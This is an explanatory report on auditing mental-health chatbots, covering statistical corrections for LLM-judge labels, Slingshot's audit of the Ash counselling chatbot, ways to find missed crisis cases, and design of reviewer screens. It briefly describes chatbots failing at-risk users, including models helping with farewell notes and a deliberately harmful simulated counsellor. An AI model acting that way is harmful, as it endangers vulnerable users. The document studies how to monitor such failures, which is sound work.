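PPI++ avoids the absurd results, but even with the ideal weight it would reduce the variance by only about 2%. In practice, the service has to estimate the weight from the same 600 readings. In the 74% of samples without a failure, the estimated weight is zero, so the method doesn't use the judge and reports a rate of zero with no uncertainty.

Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ is certain to match or improve on human labels alone only when samples are large, although earlier work had suggested that it always does. In small samples, errors in estimating the weight can make the results worse. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation between the judge's and the reviewers' labels exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of human labels. Failure labels are far from a bell curve, so this threshold is only a rule of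 thumb. The common version of PPI++ also reports intervals that are too narrow. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, its 95% intervals contained the true value 87% of the time.

A different correction uses the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate (one minus specificity):

estimate = (judge's rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For the second service, this gives (1.8% − 1.01%) ÷ (83.3% − 1.01%), or 0.96%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, favour this formula because it stays valid when the share of failures in the human-labelled set differs from the share in real traffic. A service could then add many failures to the set it uses to measure the judge. The formula does require the judge to make errors at the same rates on the labelled set and in real traffic, but CMD-1's specificity was 12% on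 its first test set and 97% in live use.

Lee and colleagues also work out when a corrected judge beats using the same human effort on a simple random sample. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula implies that both must exceed about 99.0% when the failure rate is 1%, and about 99.95% when it is 0.05%. Roughly, the judge's false alarm rate must be lower than the real failure rate. None of the seven judges they tested on a public set of chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, even though failures there were not rare. A judge did qualify on an easier set.

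The formula also requires the judge's sensitivity. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates it in the usual way, as the share of human-identified failures that the judge also marks. This share can't be calculated if the sample contains no such failures.

Adding more judge labels does not solve these problems. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) applied prediction-powered inference to 17.7 million posts that a classifier had labelled. The corrected intervals were about ±2.5 percentage points. Treating the classifier's labels as true would have given ±0.02 points, which ignores nearly all of the error. *The RAT* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, added up to 5,000 judge labels to 200 human ones and concluded that the judge labels could not replace even a modest amount of human labelling when the judge's false positive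 rate was high.

The human labels need to be recent as well as numerous. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using the same judge error rates for two models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. This is another reason to label a random sample of the new version's conversations after replacing the chatbot.

All of these corrections assume the reviewers are right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that if they are wrong, the service measures only the judge's agreement with them, and their errors carry over into the corrected rate. In the second service's sample, if the reviewers had missed two failures among the 980 conversations the judge left unflagged, counting them would raise the reviewers' rate from 1.2% to 1.4% and the basic corrected estimate from 1.0% to 1.2%.

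## How to find out what the flags miss

Reviewers who read only flagged conversations see the software's false alarms but not its misses.

A detector's miss rate is the share of true cases that it leaves unflagged, or one minus its sensitivity. If 100 conversations contain suicidal thoughts and the software flags 85, the miss rate is 15%. The service's failure rate may be much lower, because the chatbot can respond well to what the user writes even without a flag. If it does so in 14 of the 15 missed conversations, the service has failed only one of those 15 users. The failure rate can also be higher than the miss rate, for example if the software flags all 100 conversations but the chatbot replies poorly in 30.

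How much a missed conversation matters depends on what the flag would have done. If it would have brought in a clinician, the user goes without one. If it would only have displayed a crisis line number, the user loses little when the chatbot gives the same number itself.

Studies sometimes use "false negative" both for a detector's misses and for a service's failures. In Slingshot AI's audit of its counselling chatbot Ash, a false negative is a conversation about suicide or self-harm in which the user received no crisis resources from any part of the system. The researchers found three. Here, the term means a true case that was not flagged, and by that definition Ash's detector had at least 80 false negatives.

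### How Ash handles risk

Two systems in Ash read what the user writes. The first is the conversational model, which Slingshot trained on psychotherapy data and expert annotations. It writes the replies and is supposed to offer crisis resources when the danger seems high enough.

The second is a two-stage classifier that runs in parallel and processes only the user's messages. A fast filter runs first, followed by a slower language model. If the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach a person. Ash also enters a "risk mitigation mode", in which the system monitors its replies more closely for up to five turns.

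The banner appears regardless of what Ash is writing. If a user describes an overdose from ten years ago, Ash may rightly keep discussing it while the banner offers a crisis line. But the classifier doesn't process Ash's replies, so it can't detect harmful ones.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations

Slingshot's researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025. All came from users who had agreed to share their data for research, and each had at least three messages. The researchers ran an LLM judge four times on every conversation to assess whether it should be flagged for suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

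For September, one "yes" out of four was enough for the judge to flag a conversation. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep reading, so for December the researchers required three. In both months, clinicians read only the conversations that the judge had flagged and Ash's classifier had not. Two psychologists labelled each conversation, and a third resolved disagreements.

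| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| "Yes" answers required | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| – also flagged by the classifier, not sent to clinicians | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| – sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | | | 80 |
| – of these, without crisis resources | | | 3 |

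The clinicians rejected 264 of the 344 conversations as false alarms. In 77 of the 80 they confirmed, the classifier had missed the risk, but Ash itself had offered crisis resources. The other three involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

In early 2026, Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, called the results of the audit's first version reassuring. He added that nobody knew what the judge had missed, so the count of failures was a lower bound (Insel, 2026, *Chatbot Safety*).

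In the latest version of the audit, clinicians checked for missed cases by reading a random sample of 600 of the 20,000 conversations, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's results. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The judge, at the stricter December threshold, had flagged all six and 5 of the other 594.

If the judge flags all six of the relevant conversations in a sample, its measured sensitivity is 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%. With so few cases, the judge could still be missing nearly half of the conversations it is meant to flag.

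### Three failures in 800, or up to 100 in 20,000

The audit supports three very different figures for how often Ash's users went without crisis resources.

The lowest rate the researchers highlight is 3 in 800, or 0.38%. It is hard to interpret because the 800 include 80 confirmed cases, 264 false alarms and 456 conversations that no clinician read in this step. Among the confirmed cases alone, the rate is 3 in 80, or almost 4%.

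The three failures are 0.015% of the 20,000 conversations. Dividing three by the judge's sensitivity gives an estimate that includes the failures it missed. This estimate is 3 if the sensitivity is 100% and about 5.5 if it is 54%.

The last figure uses only the random sample. Clinicians found no failures in its 600 conversations, so by the rule of three the true failure rate is probably below 0.5%. That could still mean up to 100 failures in 20,000 conversations.

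The 5.5 is so much lower than the 100 because only the 5.5 depends on the judge's ability to find failures. Readers who trust the judge can believe there were about five failures, but those who don't can conclude only that there were no more than about 100.

A failure rate of 0.5% across all conversations could mean a much higher rate among users at risk, because most conversations with Ash have nothing to do with suicide or self-harm. If 1% of them do, as in the random sample, there were about 200 such conversations in the 20,000, and 100 failures would mean that half of those users received no crisis resources. With no failures among the six true cases, the failure rate for users at risk could still be as high as 39%. The true rate is probably far lower, since Ash also gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 cases that its classifier missed, but those 80 are only the cases that the judge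 found.

### Does the judge find failures as easily as other cases?

Dividing by 54% assumes that the judge is as likely to flag a conversation in which Ash failed as one in which Ash did well. The random sample can't test this because it contained no failures.

There is good reason to doubt the assumption, because Ash and the judge are both language models and the judge may miss the same faint hints that Ash misses. If the judge caught only 30% of the failures, the three it found would imply about ten in total. It could still catch nearly all the conversations that Ash handled well, and so look almost perfect in a sample of six.

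Tests of other models suggest that many struggle with faint hints. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a test by Mpathic in which six major models held role-played conversations designed by clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. A review of four studies, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, found that chatbots matched clinical benchmarks adequately when risk was very high or very low, but not in between. Those studies tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, and none tested Slingshot's judge.

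One of Ash's users wrote about self-harm in a private code of symbols and colours. The researchers report that Ash's model recognised such codes and offered crisis resources. If the model had not understood the code, an audit could have missed the failure completely. The judge might not have understood the code either, and a clinician reading the conversation blind could have taken it for a chat about colours. The judge does receive summaries of the user's earlier sessions, which should help if the user has ever explained the code.

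The judge's instructions may cause further misses. They describe false alarms as seriously harmful because a wrongly flagged user feels misunderstood. That concern is sensible for a banner, which the user sees, but in an audit the user never learns about the flag, and a false alarm only takes up a reviewer's time. The instructions also treat a user's explicit denial of intent as strong evidence of safety, yet Insel notes that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked.

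### One total from two thresholds

The failure rate among flagged conversations can change with the flagging rule even when Ash's behaviour stays the same. The 800 flagged conversations come from September, when one "yes" was enough to flag a conversation, and December, when three were required. If the months were otherwise alike, the judge would have flagged about 1,150 conversations using the September rule in both, and the three failures would be 0.26% of them. Using the December rule in both, it would have flagged about 450, and the same three failures would be 0.67%.

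The stricter rule could also have missed failures, because clinicians did not read the December conversations with one or two "yes" answers. There were probably a few hundred of these, including those the classifier had caught. The judge's measured sensitivity also applies only to the December rule, so dividing the combined total by it is a rough adjustment at best.

### Is a crisis line number a good response?

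The audit counts a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources. A conversation would therefore pass even if Ash offered a phone number and then said something cruel.

Bentley and colleagues' test of chatbots is much more demanding than Slingshot's audit. It has five ratings, and providing crisis resources is only part of one. A chatbot that gives the crisis number without asking what the user meant could therefore pass Slingshot's audit but get the test's worst rating for failing to confirm the risk.

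The number may also be wrong. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another review, cites a study of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often could not give accurate information about them. Insel says there is little evidence that displaying even a correct number is effective. In the only study he knows of on whether people use the number, about a third of users said they would, but nobody verified how many called.

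The criterion can also be too strict. Someone who talks about self-injury that stopped years ago may need a thoughtful conversation more than a phone number. Slingshot's researchers themselves warn that judging safety only by whether a reply contains hotline text can be misleading. They may have counted some reasonable replies among the three failures and some poor ones among the 77 successes.

### The 456 conversations left out of clinical review

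The researchers did not send clinicians the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier had flagged, because the classifier had triggered the banner and the audit counted that as the user receiving crisis resources.

This is reasonable if the only question is whether the user received a number. But these were probably some of the most openly suicidal conversations in the data, and the step designed to find failures did not cover what Ash said in them. The banner may also have appeared late, since software can detect a risky conversation but miss its first risky messages, as the Sword Health study showed.

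Leaving these conversations unread also makes the classifier's miss rate uncertain. If all 456 were true cases, the classifier caught 456 and missed 80, a miss rate of 15%. But then 536 of the 20,000 conversations, or 2.7%, would have contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and a random 600 should have included about 16. The clinicians found six, and a count that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

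The most likely explanation is that many of the 456 were false alarms raised by both the judge and the classifier, although the clinicians who read the random sample may also have been stricter. If there were about 200 true cases, as the random sample suggests, the 80 misses are 40% of them. This estimate is very uncertain, because six cases in a sample of 600 are consistent with anything from about 70 to 430 in the full 20,000. Even with 430 true cases, the miss rate would be 19%.

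So Ash's classifier may have missed two in five users at risk, while perhaps only 3 in 200 went without crisis resources. If both estimates are roughly right, the conversational model gave crisis resources to many of the users the classifier missed. Slingshot would then have to be very careful when replacing that model, because a new version that was slightly worse at recognising risk would leave more of these users without crisis resources.

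### Other ways to look for misses

A random sample gives a failure rate without relying on a detector, but Slingshot's clinicians would have had to read 6,000 conversations to see about 60 true cases instead of six. Several methods that take less work can find individual cases the flags missed, though they are less useful for estimating how many there are.

**Reading just below the threshold.** If the software's scores are informative, misses should be more common just below the threshold than far below it. Slingshot's September batch allowed this check because clinicians read conversations with one or two "yes" answers that the December rule would have excluded. However, running one judge four times mainly shows where its answers vary. If it can't interpret a user's private code, it will probably answer "no" all four times.

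**User complaints** take little effort to read and sometimes reveal a failure that no reviewer had thought of. But users usually don't know when the software should have flagged their message and didn't, so complaints are probably more useful for finding false alarms, such as a crisis banner that appears after a joke.

**Later adverse events.** Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. NPR reports that neither her parents nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. Months later, her best friend found on her laptop nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had been using as a therapist called Harry. An operator may learn of such a death only if the family finds the conversations and gets in touch, so a lack of reported deaths is very weak evidence of safety.

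A death also doesn't prove that the chatbot failed, since people in the care of good therapists die by suicide too. Reviewers need to judge the conversations by the usual criteria. Mixing them with conversations from other users would help, because reviewers who know the outcome tend to see warnings everywhere.

A second detector that works differently from the first can help estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose detector A finds 60 true cases and detector B finds 50, with 40 in common. B found two-thirds of A's cases, so its 50 are probably about two-thirds of all cases, which makes 75 in total. Together the detectors found 70, leaving about five that neither found. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then catching a second sample.

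The calculation underestimates what both detectors missed if they tend to miss the same conversations. Two language models that both miss veiled hints, for example, will agree closely and make the estimate too low. Both sets of flags also need checking. Slingshot's clinicians read the conversations that only the judge had flagged, but the procedure did not include those that only the classifier had flagged, which would have been an obvious place to look for cases the judge missed.

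A questionnaire has different weaknesses from a language model. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a system that combined the two for Sona, a wellness chatbot. Participants answered a standard question about how often in the past two weeks they had thought they would be better off dead or thought of hurting themselves. A language model also read each conversation after it ended. In 30 days, 172 of 650 participants set off 284 alerts, of which only 50 came from conversations.

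The language model didn't necessarily miss the other 234, since many of them may have ticked a box about thoughts they never mentioned to Sona. But reviewers can use the answers to choose which unflagged conversations to read, and these are the most likely to contain a hint that both the chatbot and the software missed. Confirming the alerts was difficult because clinicians reached only 73 of the 172 people (42%).

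Testers can plant test conversations by posing as users whose level of risk they have decided in advance, then check whether the software flags them. If it flags all of 60 planted conversations, its miss rate for conversations of that kind is probably below 5%. Testers could start with the simulated users of Weilnhammer and colleagues, each of whom has a defined vulnerability and aim.

Planted conversations can also test the staff and the dashboards they use. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) describes simulated crises in two apps that American schools offer to students, Alongside and Sonar. In both, a real person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes. But Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a school counsellor looking at the dashboard could easily have missed it.

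Testers who write only "I want to die" will learn little about subtler cases. In one useful script, a distressed user would ask for help with a task. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 conversations simulated by the nonprofit Transluce, in which most models were too willing to help with farewell notes or creative writing about suicide even when the user's distress should have been apparent. The service must leave planted conversations out of its failure rate, and someone must be ready to stop staff from sending an ambulance to a tester.

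### Who should do the audit

Four of the Ash audit's six authors work for the company that builds Ash, and a fifth has received research funding from it. They published the judge's full instructions and acknowledged several weaknesses, including that users who share their data may differ from those who don't. Nothing in the audit suggests bad faith, but people with an interest in the result decided what counted as a success, which conversations clinicians would read, and whether to lead with 3 in 800 or 3 in 80.

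Slingshot has kept the transcripts private to protect its users, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic but not the labelling. They can't check whether the 264 rejected conversations were harmless or what Ash said in the 456.

Independent testers usually can't see real students' conversations. Common Sense Media could choose its own criteria and publish embarrassing findings, but it worked with test accounts, so it could show that Alongside had mislabelled a disclosure but not how often this happens to real students. Its independence is also limited, since its funders include makers of some of the technologies it evaluates, although it says that companies have no influence on its tests or scores.

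Developers have advantages over outside auditors. They can see a user's earlier sessions, which may be the only way to understand a private code. They know when the model or the classifier changed, they can repeat the audit every month, and they can fix what they find. Giving outsiders the same access would let more strangers read what people wrote believing it was private.

A developer could keep most of these advantages and still let outsiders check its work. The transcripts could stay on the company's computers, where independent clinicians would read them with users' consent and under a duty of confidentiality. The clinicians should write down their definition of failure before they start and draw their own random sample from the complete list of conversations, including very short ones, because Slingshot's minimum of three messages could exclude someone who wrote once, received a bad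 reply and left.

If outside clinicians read 600 random conversations, their estimates would have intervals as wide as Slingshot's. Their time might be better spent on the conversations where the developer's decisions mattered most. At five minutes each, one clinician could read all 800 flagged Ash conversations, including the 456 that were never sent for review, in about 67 hours.

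## What the reviewer sees on the screen

At five minutes each, reading all 800 flagged Ash conversations would take about 67 hours. Whether five minutes is enough depends partly on what the screen shows. Reviewers who see only a transcript have to find any problems themselves, so most review software adds aids such as highlighted turns, a reason for the flag, a summary or a timeline of earlier sessions. These aids save time by directing reviewers' attention to some parts of the text and away from others.

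Two studies describe complete review screens in detail, one for medical diagnosis and one for simulated alcohol counselling. Neither compared its screen with and without a particular part, such as a highlight or a summary, so they can't show how much time each part saves or how many failures it hides. Arguments for or against each part are based mostly on the known errors of the software behind it.

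### The transcript and its highlights

Reviewers should see the conversation as the user saw it, with the time of each message. If a transcript of an Ash conversation leaves out the crisis banner, for example, a reviewer could think the user was offered no help when they had a crisis number on their screen. If a user writes that they have the pills on the table and then sends nothing for six hours, a reviewer can't see that gap without timestamps.

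When a service compares two versions of its chatbot, the screen should hide which version wrote the replies. Reviewers who know that a version is new may look harder for faults.

Highlights mark the turns that led to the flag and let the reviewer jump between them. In a 60-turn conversation with five highlights, a reviewer who reads each highlighted turn and the two turns before and after it reads at most 25 turns. But software like Sword Health's can miss risky messages or flag a risk late, so the screen should open the transcript several turns before the first highlight, and reviewers shouldn't assume that an unmarked turn is safe.

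An omission leaves no bad sentence to highlight, so the software has to highlight the user's message that called for a response, such as a hint at suicide, and state what the reply lacks.

Reviewers also need far more than two turns of context to recognise some failures. In one session from *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient compared their depression to being trapped in a flooded mine, and a "Psychologist" character on Character.AI advised them to move sideways along the walls. On its own, this could pass as encouragement. But the patient went on to describe broken fingers, then a space without walls, and finally the loss of any "me", while the chatbot kept giving advice about getting through the mine. A reviewer who saw only one highlighted reply would notice a slightly odd metaphor, and would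 have to read the whole run to see the failure.

### The reason for the flag

A short reason, such as "user mentions tablets in turn 14, reply contains no crisis resource", shows the reviewer where to look and what to check. The reviewer has to check it because the LLM judge tested by Lyu and colleagues often reported that crisis resources were missing when they were there. A reviewer can confirm or reject a named criterion with a turn number in seconds, whereas a fluent paragraph of explanation takes longer and may persuade them without giving them anything to verify.

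Seeing why a conversation was flagged can also narrow a reviewer's search too much. A reviewer who opens a conversation to look for a missing crisis number may find it, close the conversation as a false alarm, and miss the sedative dose six turns later. Reviewers can easily guard against this by asking the same questions about every conversation, whatever the reason for its flag.

### Google's clinician cockpit

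*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a screen that Google built for physicians who oversee a diagnostic chatbot. The chatbot, g-AMIE, interviews a patient by text without giving individual medical advice. It then drafts a note for the physician and a message giving the patient a diagnosis and next steps. The patient receives the message only after the physician approves it.

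To design the screen, which they call the clinician cockpit, the researchers interviewed ten outpatient physicians for an hour each. They first asked how the physicians use patient information to make decisions, then gave them 20 minutes to sketch an ideal screen. All ten wanted the note in the SOAP format they had learned in training. The format has four parts: what the patient reports (Subjective), measurements and test results (Objective), the likely diagnoses (Assessment) and the next steps (Plan). The physicians also agreed that the full conversation should be easy to reach, and they wanted to be able to edit the note.

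The finished cockpit has the main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. Physicians can edit the note and the draft but not the transcript. At the bottom, they either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested it on 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human clinicians also had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the results in the cockpit without knowing who had conducted the interview, and independent physicians rated the notes and messages before and after the edits.

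Reviewing one of g-AMIE's cases took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation. The consultation time comes from an earlier study, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the saving. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE wrote longer notes.

The edits did little for the diagnoses. In 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases (56 of 60), they did not improve diagnostic quality. These 56 include 13 cases (21.7% of the total) in which the edits made it worse, so 43 stayed about the same and only four improved. (The physicians also accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. This is a separate result that happens to have the same value.)

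Edits improved 12 of 60 cases for the early-career physicians and 10 of 60 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, more than for g-AMIE. This is most likely because the clinicians' diagnoses left more room for improvement. An automated rater found that the correct diagnosis was ranked first in 81.7% of g-AMIE's cases, 53.3% of the early-career physicians' cases and 63.3% of those handled by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

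The study may also undervalue the edits. Physicians often added safety advice or corrected invented details, and the ratings captured these changes poorly. In follow-up interviews, seven of them described the editing as mentally demanding, often because they were writing for the patient, other clinicians and billing staff at once. The independent raters may have had only one of these readers in mind. The physicians also had no training in using the cockpit.

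All of this applies to counselling audits only by analogy. The cases had known diagnoses, but there may be no single right reply to a grieving user. The physicians also rewrote advice before any patient saw it, whereas an auditor labels replies that users have already read. An audit might take less time per case because there is nothing to rewrite, or more because a page of notes can't replace a long conversation.

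One lesson that does seem to carry over is that an experienced reviewer's correction may be no better than what it replaces. A service can discover this only if it keeps both versions and has someone else compare them. Google's researchers did this, and without the comparison they could have reported the 93.3% acceptance rate as a success.

### Summaries and what they leave out

In long conversations, a good summary could save the reviewer more reading than any other part of the screen. The usual safeguard against misleading summaries is to link each statement to the turns it came from. If the user said "not really, not today" and the summary reads "user denies suicidal thoughts", the reviewer should be able to see the user's exact words with one click.

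Links only help with statements that are in the summary. In one note, g-AMIE left out the patient's upper right abdominal pain and then used the absence of that pain as evidence that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. Checking every sentence of the note against its source might not have exposed the omission. The cockpit shows the whole transcript next to the note, so a physician could have found the pain by reading the transcript, but then the note would have saved little reading.

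Fixed headings make some gaps in a summary visible. The software that writes g-AMIE's notes must fill in a list of headings, such as past illnesses and allergies, and enters "N/A" under any that the conversation didn't cover. A counselling summary could have fixed lines for suicidal thoughts, access to means, medication and crisis resources offered. A reviewer who sees "access to means: not discussed" below a disclosure of suicidal intent has probably found a failure within seconds. The model could enter "not discussed" by mistake, so the reviewer should check the transcript, for example with a text search.

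A summary's length also matters, because one that takes two minutes to read is a poor aid for reviewing a conversation that takes five. The physicians complained that g-AMIE's Subjective section was often one large paragraph, and asked for bullet points and clearer divisions. Vedadi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which record systems that displayed more patient information increased clinicians' mental workload.

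A summary seems safest when the reviewer uses it to decide which of a user's earlier sessions to open. Judging the AI's replies from a summary is much riskier, because the same kind of model may have written both the reply and the summary, and may miss the same hint both times.

### A dashboard for simulated alcohol counselling

A timeline across sessions shows patterns that no single transcript contains. For example, if a user seeks the same reassurance on 12 nights out of 14, the reviewer can see this at a glance from a row of 14 dates with 12 marked.

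Steenstra and colleagues built such timelines into a dashboard for comparing AI counsellors. Its data came from simulations in which language models played 15 patients with alcohol problems, who met six "counsellors" for up to four weekly sessions. Four of the counsellors were ordinary chatbots in different configurations, one was a chatbot instructed to be harmful, and one was an educational booklet that the patients read in instalments. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because many of the simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide.

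The dashboard opens with an overview that has one section on quality of care and another on risks. Users can filter results by counsellor, type of patient or session number, and switch many charts between overall averages and changes over time. Clicking on a crisis opens the relevant part of the transcript with the critical lines highlighted. Another view shows whether harm is concentrated in particular types of patient.

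The timelines for individual patients are unusually detailed because the software recorded ten scores for the simulated patient after every turn, including hopelessness and craving, with an explanation for each change. Real users don't have such scores. A counselling service could have a language model estimate them from the text, but plotting the estimates on a chart would make them look like measurements. It is safer to plot things that reviewers can verify, such as dates, flags, crisis banners and the user's own questionnaire answers.

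Charts of totals can mislead even when every number is correct. The deliberately harmful chatbot in the study had fewer recorded suicidal crises than the ordinary ones, probably because its patients left before they could express one. A manager who looked only at these counts might have chosen the harmful chatbot. Timelines and totals therefore need to show when users stopped coming and how many sessions each count covers.

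Nine people tried the dashboard: three mental health professionals, two AI developers, two testers who look for weaknesses in AI systems, and two policy experts. After a five-minute tutorial and five minutes of free exploration, they did three short tasks. Two were suited to their roles, such as judging whether an AI counsellor was safe enough for a referral. In the third, everyone considered whether they would use any of the AI counsellors themselves. They then filled in questionnaires and gave interviews.

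Nine people gave the dashboard an average score of 76.7 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire. The researchers describe this as well above the usual average of 68, but with so few people the 95% interval runs from about 66 to 87, so the dashboard could be about average. On nine questions about usefulness and trust, the mean was 4.0 out of 5.

A study this small is good at finding common problems. If a third of all users would stumble over something, the chance that at least one of nine does is 97%. For problems that only clinicians would notice, the chance is 70%, because only three participants were clinicians. The participants did find a serious gap. Without results for human counsellors, they couldn't tell whether a high rate of bad outcomes was due to the AI or normal for such patients.

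The study reported no measure of speed or accuracy and no comparison with another tool, so it can't show whether the dashboard helps people find more failures or find them faster. People can also feel that a screen gives them good insight and still be wrong. One tester was sceptical of the simulated data but withdrew every criticism after the researchers described how they had validated the simulated patients. The explanation may well have deserved that trust, but the tester had no chance to check it.

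### Labels, escalation and the record

Putting the label form on a separate page encourages reviewers to answer from memory. If the form sits next to the transcript and the reviewer has to select a turn for each answer, a second reader can later see what the first one meant.

Checklists can make the questions more concrete. For crises, Steenstra and colleagues score whether the counsellor assessed the danger, tried to reduce it, recommended emergency services and, where possible, alerted a human. Ticking "recommended emergency services" but not "assessed the danger" describes the failure more usefully than giving the reply two stars.

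The form also needs a "can't tell" option. Without one, reviewers who lack the context will guess, and their guesses will look like judgements.

The escalation button should be separate from the labels. A user may be in danger even though the chatbot replied well, and a reviewer who has to record a failure before calling for help will either delay the call or record a false failure. The screen should also show how long ago the user last wrote, because an audit may reach a conversation weeks later, when a phone call about something the user wrote could do more harm than good.

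One button is probably too few. The physicians in Google's study found two options restrictive and asked for others, including calling the patient themselves and sending an ambulance. Vedadi and colleagues also describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the telehealth company Alan Health, whose supervising doctors can edit a reply or stop the conversation and take over. An auditor can't take over a finished conversation, but could choose between an urgent call, a routine check by a clinician and a report to the engineers. Cerebral's crisis alerts needed only two buttons because the specialists who used them were also the responders.

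For every decision, the tool should record the first label, any later change and the reason for it, who made each and when, and how the conversation entered the sample. It should also record what the screen displayed at the time. Without that, a service that adds summaries in March and sees its failure rate fall in April can't tell whether the chatbot improved or reviewers started to rely on summaries that omit failures.

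### Showing the AI's label or hiding it

Many tools show the software's verdict before the reviewer has read any of the conversation. This helps reviewers find problems they might have overlooked, and in an emergency the verdict should not be hidden. But reviewers who see the verdict first may agree with it too readily.

In an audit, such agreement also distorts the measurement of the software. Suppose a batch contains 40 failures and an LLM judge flags 30 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. Reviewers who read every conversation without seeing the labels, and find all 40 failures, will calculate the correct figure. If they see the labels, and pass five of the ten missed failures because the judge marked them "no failure", they will count only 35 failures and calculate a sensitivity of 30 in 35, or 86%.

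The same thing happens with false alarms. If reviewers confirm a few harmless conversations as failures because they saw a flag, both the judge's positive predictive value and the chatbot's reported failure rate go up.

It is unclear how strongly visible labels sway people who read counselling transcripts, because the nearest experiments, several of which Vedadi and colleagues cite, involve other kinds of decisions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI by making people think for themselves, for example by committing to an answer before they see the AI's. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) reported that explanations can also reduce overreliance. But more explanation isn't always better. In work on breast cancer care by Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), which Vedadi and colleagues also cite, making the AI's advice easier to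 interpret could increase mental workload, largely because of lengthy text.

Google's study doesn't settle the question either, because its physicians always saw the draft diagnosis first and no group had to write down its own before seeing it. Their edits made 13 of g-AMIE's diagnoses worse and improved four, which is hard to explain by too much deference alone. Perhaps a screen built around editing encourages people to change things. Reviewers who see an AI's label could likewise disagree with it too often, particularly if they think their job is to find the AI's mistakes.

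The argument for hiding the AI's label is strong when reviewers read conversations to measure the failure rate or the software's errors. The screen saves the reviewer's verdict before it shows the AI's label and the reason for it. The reviewer can then add a second verdict but can't overwrite the first. This second look takes little time. If a service reads 600 conversations in 50 hours and the reviewer and the software disagree on 60 of them, spending another minute on each of the 60 adds one hour.

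The reviewer's first verdicts are the right ones for calculating the software's sensitivity. Second verdicts correct errors only where the reviewer's label differed from the software's, so errors common to both remain. Second verdicts are still useful for deciding what to repair. If the labels still differ, a third reviewer can decide without knowing which label came from the software.

Highlights make it harder to keep the software's verdict from reviewers, because a highlighted turn shows that the software found something. One solution is to highlight the three highest-scoring turns in every conversation, flagged or not. Reviewers would get some help with long transcripts without learning the overall verdict. The published accounts of these tools include no test of this arrangement on counselling conversations, but a service could try it by randomly assigning half its reviews to a screen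 without highlights.

### One conversation or thousands

Some tools start from a whole collection of transcripts instead of a single one. The best known were built for other purposes.

| Tool | Built for | What the user browses |
|---|---|---|
| Docent | Transcripts of AI agents carrying out tasks | Transcripts, with help from language-model assistants |
| Inspect Scout | Transcripts from AI evaluations | Results of automated scans |
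| Transect | Long evaluations of AI agents | A timeline of turns for each run |
| Clio | Use and misuse of a general assistant | Clusters of similar conversations |

*Transect* (2026) describes how the first three tools differ. Docent helps people explore transcripts interactively. Transect, which builds on Inspect Scout, applies the same analysis to every run and shows several kinds of label on one timeline, where users can follow a mark back to the source text. A counselling audit could use the same layout for user risk, chatbot failures and crisis banners. But the paper warns that arranging the evidence does not make a few observations statistically sufficient.

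In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents, researchers using Docent began with simple questions, such as whether an agent had followed its instructions, and refined most of them into full decision trees for an LLM judge. They then compared how often agents succeeded with and without a given flag. A counselling service could check whether conversations with a particular flag contain more failures than others, and remove any flag that makes no difference.

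Clio is further from ordinary reading, because analysts browse groups of similar conversations on a map or in a hierarchy. They can colour the groups by size, language or the share of conversations that a safety classifier flagged. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses the tool to study conversations with its assistant Claude. A language model first extracts features from each conversation, such as the topic. The software then groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group.

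Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. A person reading them at five minutes each would need more than 8,300 hours. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered their topics with 94% accuracy.

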